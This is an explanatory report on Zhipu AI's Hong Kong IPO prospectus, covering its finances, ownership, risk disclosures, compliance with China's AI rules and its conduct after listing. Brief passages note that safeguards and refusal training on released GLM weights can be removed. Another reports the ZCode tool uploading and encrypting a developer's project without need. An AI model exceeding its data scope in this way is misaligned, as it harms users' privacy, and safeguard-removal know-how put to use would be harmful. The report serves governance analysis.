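# Zhipu AI's Hong Kong IPO Prospectus and Its AI Risk Disclosures

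## What did Zhipu file, and how should its risk section be read?

Zhipu AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. It is registered as Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited and markets itself abroad as Z.ai. In December 2025 it published the documents for a share offering in Hong Kong, and its shares began trading there on 8 January 2026. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu on Hong Kong and US law, called it the world's first stock market launch by a developer of large AI models. Because a company that sells shares to the public must tell buyers what could go wrong, Zhipu had to describe in writing, under legal liability, the hazards of its technology, its duties under Chinese AI rules and its place on a US export control list.

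### The company

A group from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu in June 2019. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer science professor, led the team, according to the Chinese business outlet Caijing (*智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元*, 2026). Zhipu's models are called GLM, for General Language Model. The company launched its GLM training framework in 2021 and released GLM-130B as open source a year later. By the time of the listing, its main model was GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and it had already released an update, GLM-4.6. Its stated long-term aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI).

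By June 2025, Zhipu had more than 8,000 institutional customers, including private companies and public bodies. Frost & Sullivan, its industry consultant for the listing, estimated that Zhipu earned 6.6% of China's 2024 revenue from large language models. By that measure, it was China's second-largest developer and its largest independent one. The market was still small, at RMB5.3 billion.

Zhipu earned 84.8% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 from on-premise deployment, in which it installs a model on the customer's own machines. This business had a gross margin of 59.1%. Cloud services, which customers pay for by subscription or by use, brought in the other 15.2% and earned no gross profit. The split also matters for safety, because a developer can monitor and shut off a service it runs itself far more easily than a model on a customer's servers.

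### From draft to prospectus

Zhipu first aimed to list in Shanghai. In April 2025 it registered for the investment-bank "guidance" that mainland companies go through before applying to list at home, but it later withdrew and replaced that filing, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu Files New IPO Registration Guidance* (2026). By the summer it was also pursuing a Hong Kong listing. It submitted its plan to the China Securities Regulatory Commission on 3 July, as mainland companies must before listing overseas, and the regulator confirmed on 15 December that the filing was complete.

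On 19 December, after the Hong Kong exchange's listing hearing, Zhipu published a post-hearing draft, a nearly finished text with the price, number of shares and other terms of the sale replaced by the word "redacted". Hong Kong's rules require such a draft so that the public can read about an applicant early, but it is not an offer. In an announcement that day, Zhipu (Knowledge Atlas Technology) warned that the authorities could still accept, return or reject the application, and told investors to rely only on the prospectus it would later register with the Registrar of Companies.

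The prospectus followed on 30 December, with most of its information current as of 22 December. Where the two texts differ, the prospectus takes precedence because people could apply for shares based on it and sue over its contents.

Zhipu offered 37,419,500 new H shares (shares of a mainland company that trade in Hong Kong) at HK$116.20 each. It initially set aside 5% for the Hong Kong public and the rest for international buyers, excluding American investors. The sale raised about HK$4.35 billion before costs. According to Linklaters, eleven cornerstone investors, who commit to buy in advance, took more than HK$2.98 billion of that. Zhipu earmarked about 70% of the net proceeds for research on general-purpose models. On the first morning of trading, the shares reached HK$126, which valued the company at about HK$55.5 billion, according to Caixin's *China’s Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut*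 (2026).

### Why Zhipu needed Chapter 18C

Zhipu could not have listed under the exchange's ordinary financial tests, which require either a record of profits or annual revenue of at least HK$500 million together with a large market value. Zhipu had no profits, and its 2024 revenue was RMB312.4 million, or roughly HK$340 million.

| RMB million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
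| Revenue | 57.4 | 124.5 | 312.4 | 190.9 |
| Research and development | 84.4 | 528.9 | 2,195.4 | 1,594.7 |
| Loss | 143.7 | 788.0 | 2,958.0 | 2,357.9 |

In 2024 Zhipu spent seven yuan on research and development, much of it on computing, for every yuan of revenue. Its loss that year included a non-cash charge of RMB468.9 million, because earlier investors' right to sell their shares back to the company had grown in value. That right ended with the listing. Zhipu still used an average of RMB327.3 million in cash a month in the first half of 2025. At the end of October it had RMB8.9 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank facilities, enough for a little over two years at that pace.

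Chapter 18C of the Listing Rules, in force since 2023, admits companies in fields such as AI, robotics and new materials based on their expected market value, with a lower revenue requirement or none. Zhipu used this route as a "commercial company", the category for applicants that already have substantial sales, with an expected value above HK$6 billion. It must warn buyers prominently that such shares are hard to value and that their price may be inflated. The route also affects how the risk section reads, because a company with large losses and a short record has more to warn about, and its shareholders are relying on technology that does not exist yet.

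### Who owns it

Five of the founders agreed in April 2023 to vote together: Liu Debing, who chairs the board, Tang Jie, Li Juanzi, Xu Bin and Zhang Peng. Three partnerships are also part of the agreement, one controlled by Liu and two that hold shares for employees. The group held 33.03% of the company before the offering and 30.22% after it, just above the 30% at which the exchange treats holders as controlling shareholders.

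Market data pages give a much higher figure. The Hong Kong financial data site etnet shows 54.80% beside the names of Li Juanzi, Zhang Peng and Xu Bin on the day of listing. Disclosure rules attribute the group's joint holding to each member, so all three entries refer to the same 123 million shares. The percentage is also calculated only against the class of shares that do not trade in Hong Kong. The 123 million shares are about 28% of the whole company.

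The delivery company Meituan invested RMB300 million in 2023 and held 4.27% of Zhipu before the offering. Other outside investors included Ant Group, Tencent, the venture capital firms Legend Capital and Qiming, and Prosperity7, a fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco.

State-backed investors put large sums into Zhipu late in its fundraising. The company raised more than RMB8.36 billion in eight rounds before the listing. In December 2024, three funds connected with the governments of Beijing and Tianjin supplied RMB1.75 billion of the RMB1.92 billion raised that month. In the first half of 2025, Zhuhai Huafa, a state-owned group from the southern city of Zhuhai, and a fund from Shanghai's Pudong district put in RMB500 million each. These five investors provided about a third of all the money but received only about 11% of the shares, because they paid RMB60.52 a share, compared with the RMB17.42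 Meituan had paid. This is a rough estimate based on the investors' names, and the true public share could be higher or lower. Some of the five may have private partners, and the count leaves out other funds with public money in them, such as one linked to the national social security fund.

The state was a major source of cash in the year before the listing, but the founders kept the largest block of votes. Shareholdings alone cannot show how much influence officials have over the company.

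### What a risk factor can and cannot show

A risk factor is a passage in which a company warns investors of something that could harm its business or its share price. The warning also protects the company legally. Hong Kong law makes directors and others who authorise a prospectus liable for untrue statements in it, and it treats a material omission as an untrue statement. If a shareholder later loses money because of some danger, the company has a good defence only if it warned of that danger. An extra warning does a company little harm, since competitors print the same ones. Companies therefore list many risks, and a long list doesn't mean that a company is unusually worried.

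Lawyers draft much of the prospectus. The sponsor, in Zhipu's case the Hong Kong securities arm of the investment bank China International Capital Corporation, submits the application to the exchange and must conduct its own investigation of the company, with its own lawyers. The exchange's staff then send questions about successive drafts until the application is ready for a hearing. These reviews can catch an unsupported fact or an omitted risk, but they are not designed to establish whether the managers believe a given warning, or how strongly. The exchange and the Securities and Futures Commission, Hong Kong's market regulator, disclaim responsibility for the prospectus's contents.

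Zhipu sorts its risks into seven categories:

- research and development
- commercialisation
- operations
- intellectual property
- financial condition and the need for more capital
- the places where it does business
- the share offering itself

The risk section has no separate heading for harm to users or the public, because a risk section is meant to cover dangers to other people only if they could also hurt shareholders. This is clearest in the summary, where Zhipu lists twelve major risks. One of them is that AGI may never be achieved.

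At the start of the section, Zhipu states that it is "not in a position to express a view on the likelihood" of any of these events. Other companies that have applied to list in Hong Kong use the same sentence word for word, along with much of the paragraph around it, so it is neither evasion nor an admission that nobody at Zhipu has tried to estimate the odds. But it lets the section use "may" and "could" for both remote possibilities and near certainties, and readers can't tell which is which.

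The wording is therefore weak evidence of what Zhipu's managers think, since alarming and bland phrases alike may come from a lawyer's template. Statements that could turn out to be false deserve more weight, such as a figure, a date, a registration with a regulator, a committee with named members or an assurance from the directors. Passages that depart from the template also deserve attention, because somebody had to write them for this company. Omissions are harder to interpret. If the prospectus never mentions a danger, the most likely reason is that the company and its advisers did not think it would matter to investors, even though it could matter a great deal to everyone else.

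### Later filings to compare

Zhipu filed Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* on 31 March 2026, and its annual report followed in April. Caijing reported 2025 revenue of RMB724 million and a net loss of RMB4,718 million. The prospectus had forecast a significantly larger loss, and the loss grew by about 60%. An annual report in Hong Kong must describe a company's principal risks, so the April report is the first chance to see which of the prospectus's warnings Zhipu kept once the offering was over.

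The company's market value rose from about HK$55.5 billion on the first morning of trading to more than HK$880 billion in late May 2026, when its shares touched HK$1,993, and the shares closed at HK$2,174 in June, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu weighs multibillion-dollar raise after 2,000% surge*. In July Zhipu sold another 19.78 million shares at HK$1,588 each and raised HK$31.4 billion, according to TMTPost's *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314亿港元* (2026). That is seven times what the original offering raised. A sale to selected investors needs no prospectus, so Zhipu could raise this money without writing a new risk section. The new shares would also have reduced the founders' group's stake to about 29%, below the 30% line, unless its members bought more.

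Zhipu's return to Shanghai may produce the most useful comparison with its Hong Kong prospectus. On 1 June 2026 Zhipu announced that it would seek RMB15 billion on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, including RMB12 billion for its foundation models. Caijing reported that by 17 June the plan had reached the regulator's acceptance check on the guidance period, one of the last steps before a formal application. A Shanghai prospectus would have to cover many of the same subjects under mainland disclosure rules. If one prospectus described a danger that the other omitted, that difference would be better evidence of deliberate choice than the wording of either document alone.

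## What dangers of AI does the prospectus describe, and who answers for them?

Zhipu devotes only a few paragraphs of its risk section to what might go wrong with AI itself. One risk factor covers flaws and misuse, another covers poor output from Zhipu's own models, and a third covers the possibility that AGI is never achieved. In each case, Zhipu describes the eventual loss to the company and its shareholders, even where others would be harmed first.

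### Misuse and faulty output

The misuse warning covers flaws or misuse, "whether actual or perceived, intended or inadvertent", by Zhipu or by anyone else. Zhipu says that third parties could use AI for inappropriate purposes or in biased ways, and that people could sue over their privacy or "personality rights", which in Chinese law include a person's name, likeness and reputation. It adds that it can't promise its precautions will always work.

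The victims in these examples are members of the public, but the warning is followed immediately by the consequences for Zhipu: lost customers, bad publicity, regulators' attention and lawsuits. The word "perceived" makes sense given this focus on Zhipu, because even a false rumour that a GLM model had helped a criminal counts as a risk, though it would hurt only the company.

Much of this is standard. A company selling AI infrastructure software, which applied to list in Hong Kong in March 2026, opened its risk section with almost the same heading. The risk factor after Zhipu's misuse warning covers office leases and is far more specific. Fourteen of Zhipu's 18 leases were not registered with the authorities, and each could bring a fine of RMB1,000 to RMB10,000, for a maximum of RMB140,000. Leases are easier to count than abuses of a language model, but investors still learn more here about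 Zhipu's leases than about how people have tried to misuse its models.

Zhipu's warning on model quality comes closer to explaining how harm might happen. If the data are inaccurate, unrepresentative or biased, or the algorithms have design faults, the models may produce "inaccurate, sub-optimal, unfair or otherwise inappropriate outputs". The warning also lists security vulnerabilities. Zhipu accepts that this could affect "user experience and outcomes", which is about as close as the passage comes to describing someone harmed by relying on a wrong answer. Zhipu then warns of cancelled contracts, lower payments and legal claims. The paragraph also mentions errors in "matching results", an odd phrase for a developer of language models and possibly left over from another company's prospectus.

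A less prominent warning, in a passage on Zhipu's short commercial record, may matter more. Zhipu says it can't guarantee that third parties will run its models well, or that it can "fully maintain quality control over our models". Most of Zhipu's revenue came from on-premise deployment, where it may learn of a failure only when the customer complains.

### The risk that AGI never arrives

Zhipu says the industry widely expects continued research to produce AGI eventually, and that it shares this belief. It says AGI would enlarge the market and bring "substantial benefits for industry participants". The danger Zhipu presents is that AGI may be technically impossible or progress may stall, leaving the company with too little return on years of investment in money and computing.

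A related warning concerns research spending. Zhipu divides the development of large models into five stages and says it has built models and agents across the first three. It warns that it cannot guarantee reaching the last two, which it calls self-perception and consciousness.

The names of the stages may overstate the engineering behind them. "Self-perception" could mean little more than a model's ability to judge what it knows. The risk factor doesn't define either stage or give a test for whether a model has reached it. The warning is still useful to investors, because most of the offering's proceeds were to fund research on general-purpose models. But it describes consciousness only as a milestone Zhipu might miss, and does not cover what could go wrong for the public or the company if a model reached it.

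### Hazards missing from the risk factors

The risk factors on research, commercialisation and operations do not mention a model escaping its operators' control, or helping someone build a weapon or break into a network. They mention cyberattacks only as something outsiders might do to Zhipu or its suppliers. They also do not mention red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but this omission is less significant because a company would normally describe its testing in the business section.

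More surprisingly, the operational warnings don't cover the risk that an agent could send a message or buy something its user never wanted. Zhipu's summary promotes AutoGLM, an agent that operates apps and websites on a user's behalf. The August 2025 version works in the cloud while the user does something else, and Zhipu says its agents can carry out multi-step tasks "without constant human input".

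The prospectus's risk warnings don't cover the open release of models. Zhipu published the weights (trained parameters) of GLM-4.5 when it launched the model, and it counted more than 45 million downloads of its open models by December 2025. Anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove the safeguards, and Zhipu can't recall it. The prospectus presents openness as a commercial strength. Its warning about model quality mentions open source only in reference to other people's software that Zhipu uses.

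The closest thing to a safety measurement in the summary is a ranking for hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. In September 2025, GLM-4.5 had the second-lowest hallucination rate in the world and the lowest in China on a leaderboard for retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which a model answers from documents supplied to it. The test uses deliberately misleading questions and counts how often a model invents an answer. A low rate is valuable in a product for banks or hospitals, although a model can also lower its rate by declining to answer more often. The test does not measure how a model handles dangerous requests, and neither do the twelve benchmarks behind Zhipu's main performance claims, of which three test agents, seven test reasoning and two test coding.

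### Does a prospectus need to cover any of this?

Zhipu can convincingly answer the complaint that it wrote about its own losses and not the public's, because a prospectus is meant to help people decide what the shares are worth, not to report on safety. Zhipu could hardly have put a price on losing control of a model, and a page of speculation about catastrophes would have made an already long section longer without helping anyone value the company.

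The reply is a weaker excuse for leaving out dangerous capabilities altogether. Zhipu warned that a model may never become conscious, which is hardly less speculative than warning that one might act against its owner's wishes. Dangerous capabilities also became a commercial problem soon after the listing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its public release. Zhipu's lawyers couldn't have known about this in December 2025, and it happened under another government, but risk factors are plainly meant to cover events like the sudden loss of a flagship product.

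Chinese standards bodies now treat loss of control as a mainstream concern. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), drawn up by China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), includes preventing loss of control among its five principles. Its preface calls for vigilance about whether self-improving AI could exceed people's ability to predict and control it, and an appendix covers the risks of agents. The framework appeared nine months after the prospectus, so it is fairer to judge Zhipu's planned Shanghai listing against it than the Hong Kong one.

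### Who inside Zhipu is responsible

Outside the prospectus, the natural place to address safety is the company's first environmental, social and governance (ESG) report, which its board approved on 27 March 2026. Zhipu (2026) lists "technology ethics and AI safety" among 22 topics that matter to the business, and gives the nine-member board final responsibility for ESG matters.

The board has committees for audit, pay and nominations, and a three-member ESG and Strategy Committee that oversees ESG risks. This committee also reviews the company's strategy and advises on large investments and fundraising. Combining these roles could bring safety into big decisions early, but it also means the same directors oversee safety and advise on growth. At the time of the report, Zhipu was still planning to adopt a full ESG policy and set up a working group to carry it out.

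Two internal committees have day-to-day responsibility. A technology ethics committee reviews models during development and before launch, under written rules that cover everything from the start of a project to the model's retirement. A security, compliance and technology committee has a director, a deputy and separate groups for information security, data security and personal information. Zhipu doesn't name any members of either committee when describing them. It calls the ethics committee a gatekeeper but doesn't explain whom it reports to, or what happens if managers who want to launch a model disagree with it.

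The report does describe safety work that the prospectus's risk factors leave out. An internal team attacks the models' defences to find weaknesses, though the report gives no results. Zhipu also trains its models on human feedback to keep their answers in line with human values, and it says its filters guard against misuse, including cyberattacks. The company holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate is useful evidence that Zhipu has procedures and follows them, but it isn't a test of any model.

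Zhipu also sets "red lines", saying it firmly opposes the use of its technology to develop lethal autonomous weapons or to conduct surveillance that violates citizens' privacy. The weapons limit is narrower than a ban on military use. Zhipu says it enforces its limits through user agreements and technical restrictions, and reserves the right to trace violations. Tracing is harder when customers run the technology on their own premises.

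In 2025 Zhipu held only three courses on data security and customer privacy, with a total attendance of 32, at a company with more than 900 employees. It spent RMB3.18 billion on research and development that year.

### What Zhipu promised in Seoul

Before filing in Hong Kong, Zhipu had made a more specific promise as one of the 16 original signatories of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, gave a statement for the UK government's press release, which opened with the promise of AGI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit.

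In one of the voluntary commitments, each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Such a framework is supposed to set out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if a model proves too dangerous. Zhipu had not published one when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the summit.

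The Carnegie Endowment found close similarities between the Seoul list and a set of AI Safety Commitments from China's AI industry. Both include red-teaming for severe threats and openness about what models can and can't do.

### The outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies' safety practices twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) came out in the same month as the prospectus and gave Zhipu, under its Z.ai name, a D. By July 2026 the company's grade had fallen to a D-.

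| Area | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | F |
| Current harms | D | C- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F |
| Information sharing | C- | D |
| Overall score | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |

For the July edition, the institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a company survey. Five companies answered the survey, and Zhipu was the only Chinese one. Seven experts then graded each area against an absolute standard, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their marks on the American scale, which runs from 4 for an A to 0 for an F. One of the experts, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

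A fall of 0.24 points is small for a method that depends on seven people's judgement, and the institute had added two indicators since December. Zhipu's rank is more informative. It came fifth of nine, below Meta and just ahead of Alibaba Cloud, and the leader, Anthropic, got only a C+. The reviewers found Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some useful preparation for incidents.

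The F for governance looks odd because Zhipu's ESG report describes many committees, and the board had approved that report more than two months before the institute's cutoff for evidence. The grade is partly explained by the heavy weight the institute gives to whistleblower protection, which a data security committee doesn't provide. The institute found no clear channel for whistleblowers at Zhipu.

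The institute also accused Zhipu of "complete passivity" for leaving existential safety to government guidance. This criticism deserves somewhat less weight because the institute used identical words about Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. It seems to be aimed more at a Chinese way of handling the problem than at anything specific to Zhipu.

### Zhipu's conduct since the listing

Some of the hazards missing from the risk factors appeared in Zhipu's own products within the year. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Tang Jie, the founder, argued that AI security comes from openness, not barriers. Beijing was then considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models.

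A month later Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 and held back its weights on safety grounds. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said they knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly given safety as the reason for a delay before, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

The model's hacking ability explains the caution. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Working with universities and Chinese security firms, Zhipu used the model to find 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. The article calls these trials red-teaming, but they mainly show how well the model finds flaws in other people's software and don't show how well its own safeguards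 work.

Zhipu added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect only the service that Zhipu runs. Once the weights are public, users can run the model without either and can undo the refusal training with further training. Delaying the weights' release doesn't solve this, but it gives software makers time to repair flaws before attackers have the model. The delay was a real safety decision with a likely commercial cost, and it is better evidence of how Zhipu behaves than the misuse warning in the prospectus.

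Zhipu's coding tool, ZCode, uploaded a 313-megabyte snapshot of a developer's project and encrypted it with a key that only Zhipu holds, according to *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* (Stan, 2026), so nobody outside the company can confirm that it has deleted the copy. Zhipu had promised in its ESG report to collect only the data it needs and to tell users how it handles their information. The prospectus warned that Zhipu might fail to protect users' data "due to factors beyond our control", but Zhipu's own software made this upload.

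## How does Zhipu say it complies with China's rules on generative AI?

In its prospectus, Zhipu is far more specific about Chinese regulation than about misuse. It names the rules that apply to it, states how many registrations it has with the authorities and outlines how it screens content. Outsiders can check some of these statements.

### Four sets of rules

Zhipu lists four sets of AI rules, on the advice of its Chinese lawyers. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued each jointly with other government bodies.

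| Rules | In force since | Main duties | What Zhipu says about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation | March 2022 | Register algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, within ten working days of launch | 14 algorithm filings, June 2023 to November 2025 |
| Deep synthesis (AI-made text, images, audio and video) | January 2023 | Keep a database for spotting illegal material, label output, check users' real identities before they publish | Its cloud services fall under these rules |
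| Interim Measures for generative AI | August 2023 | Stop and report illegal content, protect users' data, train on lawful data; assess security and file with the CAC if the service could sway public opinion | Eight generative AI filings, August 2023 to June 2025 |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | September 2025 | Add visible labels, and hidden marks such as metadata | It labels all content that the rules cover |

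The Interim Measures are the most demanding of the four. They make a provider responsible for its model's output as if the provider had produced the content itself. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, fix the model (by retraining, for example) and tell the authorities. If a user breaks the law using the service, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report the matter.

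Zhipu's summary of these duties puts "illegal content" in quotation marks but doesn't define it. Article 4 of the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) lists what is forbidden, including content that incites people to subvert the state, overthrow the socialist system or split the country. It also bans content that harms national security or the country's image, content that promotes terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred, and violence, pornography, and false and harmful information. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and take steps against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and other traits.

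Much of the list is political, though an investor who read only Zhipu's summary might think mainly of fraud and pornography. Some of it is also vague, so a company has to guess, for example, which answers would damage the country's image. None of the duties Zhipu describes requires a developer to test whether its model can break into a network or act against its operator's wishes. A record of compliance with these rules is therefore weak evidence about the hazards that Zhipu's risk factors omit.

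### One forbidden request

If someone asks Zhipu's chatbot for a leaflet calling for the overthrow of the socialist system, the model itself may refuse because it was trained on human feedback.

Zhipu also runs an automated review, which starts from a large database of sensitive words. A word list alone would block a student's history question and miss a coded phrase, so Zhipu uses its own models to judge the context. Zhipu's account doesn't specify who chooses the words, how often the system makes mistakes, or whether the software checks the request, the answer or both.

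Zhipu says it screens high-risk content automatically and then has staff re-examine a sample. It doesn't define "high-risk", give the sample size, or say whether users can see an answer before staff review it. Sampling makes most sense as a later check on the software, because staff can't block content they don't review. The software's decision is therefore probably final for most requests.

Zhipu says least about what it does after finding prohibited content. The Interim Measures require the company to fix the model and report the content, and may require it to act against the user. Zhipu mentions only "reasonable disposal measures" and a channel for complaints. It gives no figures for blocked requests, suspended accounts or reports to the authorities. Zhipu has a good reason to keep its word list and thresholds secret, since publishing them would help people evade the filters, but that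 reason doesn't apply to annual totals or error rates.

### A filing that works like an approval

In the summary of the post-hearing draft, Zhipu states that its products had not required any regulatory approval. This comes at the end of a passage on why the products qualify for Chapter 18C. The statement is formally correct because the Chinese rules require a filing, in which a company submits information for the record, rather than a licence. The algorithm filing fits this description well, since a company can make it after launch.

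The generative AI filing gives the regulator more leverage. It comes with a security assessment, and the CAC publishes information on the services that complete the filing. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had done so, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps and functions that call on a filed model had registered with local offices. Live apps must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, so an unfiled service is easy to spot.

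According to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), the final Interim Measures dropped the fines proposed in an earlier draft. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators are to seek correction first, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious. A suspension could cost a company that sells access to a model more than a fine would.

Zhipu's risk section supports this reading, because the company warns there that failing to make a necessary filing could lead to confiscated revenue, fines or a halt to operations. The sentence about approval is therefore legally accurate, but it gives readers a poor idea of how much the business depends on keeping its filings in order.

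Zhipu made the last of its eight generative AI filings in June 2025, then released a new version of its AutoGLM agent in August and GLM-4.6 in September. This is probably because a filing covers a service and still applies when the company upgrades the model behind it. The Interim Measures provide for updates to a filing, but the CAC recorded only one update nationwide in September and October 2026. If developers seldom update their filings, the security assessment behind a service may describe an older and weaker model than the one people are using.

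### Where the rules stop

The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. In *平衡与发展*, the lawyers Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) welcomed this exemption, which was not in the earlier draft. They expected it to lighten the burden on developers during research and to reassure businesses that wanted to use AI internally.

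A bank that installs GLM on its own servers for its staff is therefore outside the Interim Measures. Zhipu would not normally see a forbidden request made to that model, because it looks at data on a client's premises only for maintenance and with the client's consent. If the bank offered its customers the same model as a chatbot, it would be serving the public and the Measures would apply.

Zhipu does not make this distinction clearly. It says the deep synthesis rules cover its "cloud-based" products, but it places its AI models and agents in general under the Interim Measures. The broader wording may be cautious, but under Article 2 it overstates how much of the business the Interim Measures applied to at the time, when most revenue came from on-premise sales.

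Yang (2026) reports in *智谱 2026 年上半年归母亏损 20.71 亿元，同比亏损收窄 12.1%* that cloud services brought in 86.5% of Zhipu's RMB954 million revenue in the first half of 2026. Chinese regulators can suspend the cloud services that Zhipu offers to the mainland public, so the rules now matter much more to its income than they did at the time of the prospectus.

Many cloud customers build their own apps on Zhipu's models, and those apps may need a local registration. Zhu and Lü (2026) write in *企业AI备案了吗？* that companies often underestimate the question of whether they can launch as soon as they connect a model. Zhipu passes some of the responsibility to customers by contract. Its platform agreement, *大模型开放平台用户协议* (2024), requires them to follow Zhipu's usage rules and its notice on security review.

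The clearest gap in the Interim Measures' coverage is open-weight downloads abroad. The Measures govern services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a developer in Berlin who downloads GLM and serves European users. A company that used the same weights for a public chatbot in Shanghai would have to comply with the rules itself.

It is less clear how the rules apply to Zhipu's overseas website, Z.ai. Zhipu argues that the site doesn't target people in China, because it is in English and users can register without a Chinese phone number or identity card, but accepts that people in China can still use it. Zhipu makes this argument about the export of personal data, but whom a site serves also matters under the Interim Measures. If a regulator decided that Z.ai served the mainland public, Zhipu would find it harder to show that it checks users' real identities, because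 it doesn't require a Chinese phone number or identity card.

### Training data and security reviews

Zhipu trains its models on data from public websites, public datasets and commercial vendors. It requires vendors to confirm that they obtained the data lawfully and to compensate Zhipu if they did not. For public sources, it says it limits what it collects so that the data contain no sensitive personal information.

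Zhipu is less confident in the risk section, where it warns that it can't guarantee that its vendors obey the law, or that it can filter out or anonymise personal data effectively, given the "inherent limitations of current data processing technologies". This account is more believable, because nobody can check a collection of that size by hand. Compensation from a vendor would cover only the financial loss and would not remove the data from a trained model.

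Another risk is a cybersecurity review, in which the government examines whether a company's purchases, data handling or foreign listing could threaten national security. An online platform that holds personal information on more than a million users must apply for one before it lists in a foreign country. Zhipu's lawyers advised that the company did not have to apply, because Hong Kong does not count as foreign for this purpose.

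Zhipu could still face a review. If the authorities classified its model platform as critical infrastructure, the company would need one before buying network products that might affect national security. The authorities could also open a review on their own initiative if they decided that Zhipu's products or data might affect national security. Zhipu points out that the rules do not explain how officials would judge this.

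### The directors' assurance

The directors conclude that Zhipu complied with the AI rules "in all material respects", and the company does not expect the rules to have a material adverse effect. Its Chinese lawyers confirmed the directors' view, and the sponsor found nothing material to contradict it. But in the risk section, Zhipu warns that regulators may not always consider its compliance measures sufficient.

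These statements can both be true because the directors were describing the record up to 22 December 2025, while the warning is mainly about what regulators might decide later. The directors ruled out any administrative penalty under the AI rules, but only "material" inquiries, notices and warnings, so their assurance does not cover minor ones.

Zhipu gives a separate assurance about data protection, but in May 2025 a centre affiliated with China's police named its app among 35 that collected personal data illegally, according to MLex's *Chinese AI startup Kimi, Zhipu among 35 apps cited for data-protection violations* (2025). The centre's testers found that Zhipu had collected more data than users had authorised. The OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025) identifies the app as the chatbot Zhipu Qingyan and dates the findings between 16 April and 15 May.

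The centre's finding fell within the period the directors were describing. In the data protection passage, Zhipu reports no material penalties or orders to correct its practices, and no investigations or warnings, but does not mention the finding. Yet in its summary of the rules for apps, Zhipu lists "public reporting" among the consequences of collecting data illegally.

Zhipu could reply that the assurance was true because a published test result is not a formal warning, and the company may have fixed the app well before December. But the finding was recent, public and relevant, and Zhipu could have disclosed it in one sentence. Investors should take the assurance to mean that no regulator had formally punished Zhipu, which is a lower standard than having no known violations.

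### What changed in 2026

China tightened its supervision of AI products after the listing. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, lists the first results of a CAC campaign against abuses of AI. By July the regulator had taken action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. No action against Zhipu under the AI rules is known from 2026, although these totals do not identify the companies involved.

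New rules on human-like AI services also took effect in July. They could affect Zhipu because it promotes its GLM-4-Voice model as offering natural, emotional and human-like communication. Whether the rules apply will depend on the products Zhipu and its customers build with the model.

The CAC has also begun to identify phone-based AI services separately in its filing notices, with seven in July and three more in September and October. Zhipu counted about 80 million phones, computers and vehicles using its models by December 2025. When a model runs entirely on a phone, requests don't have to pass through Zhipu's servers, so they are as hard for the company to screen as those from on-premise customers. China's main planning agency has also said it will speed up work on a national AI law.

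Zhipu may soon have to describe its compliance again, this time to mainland investors. In July it denied reports that it had withdrawn its plan to list in Shanghai, according to ITHome's *智谱回应“撤回 A 股辅导备案”* (2026). A Shanghai prospectus would give it another chance to address the May 2025 finding.

In September Zhipu announced a "no data retention" option for its model platform, which China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) called one of the strictest privacy arrangements from a major Chinese provider. The option would reduce the harm from a leak or from excessive collection. It also conflicts with the Interim Measures, which require a provider to keep records when it discovers illegal use of its service. Zhipu will have to make an exception for those cases, and customers will need to know how broad it is.

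## What did the Entity List designation restrict, and what were investors told?

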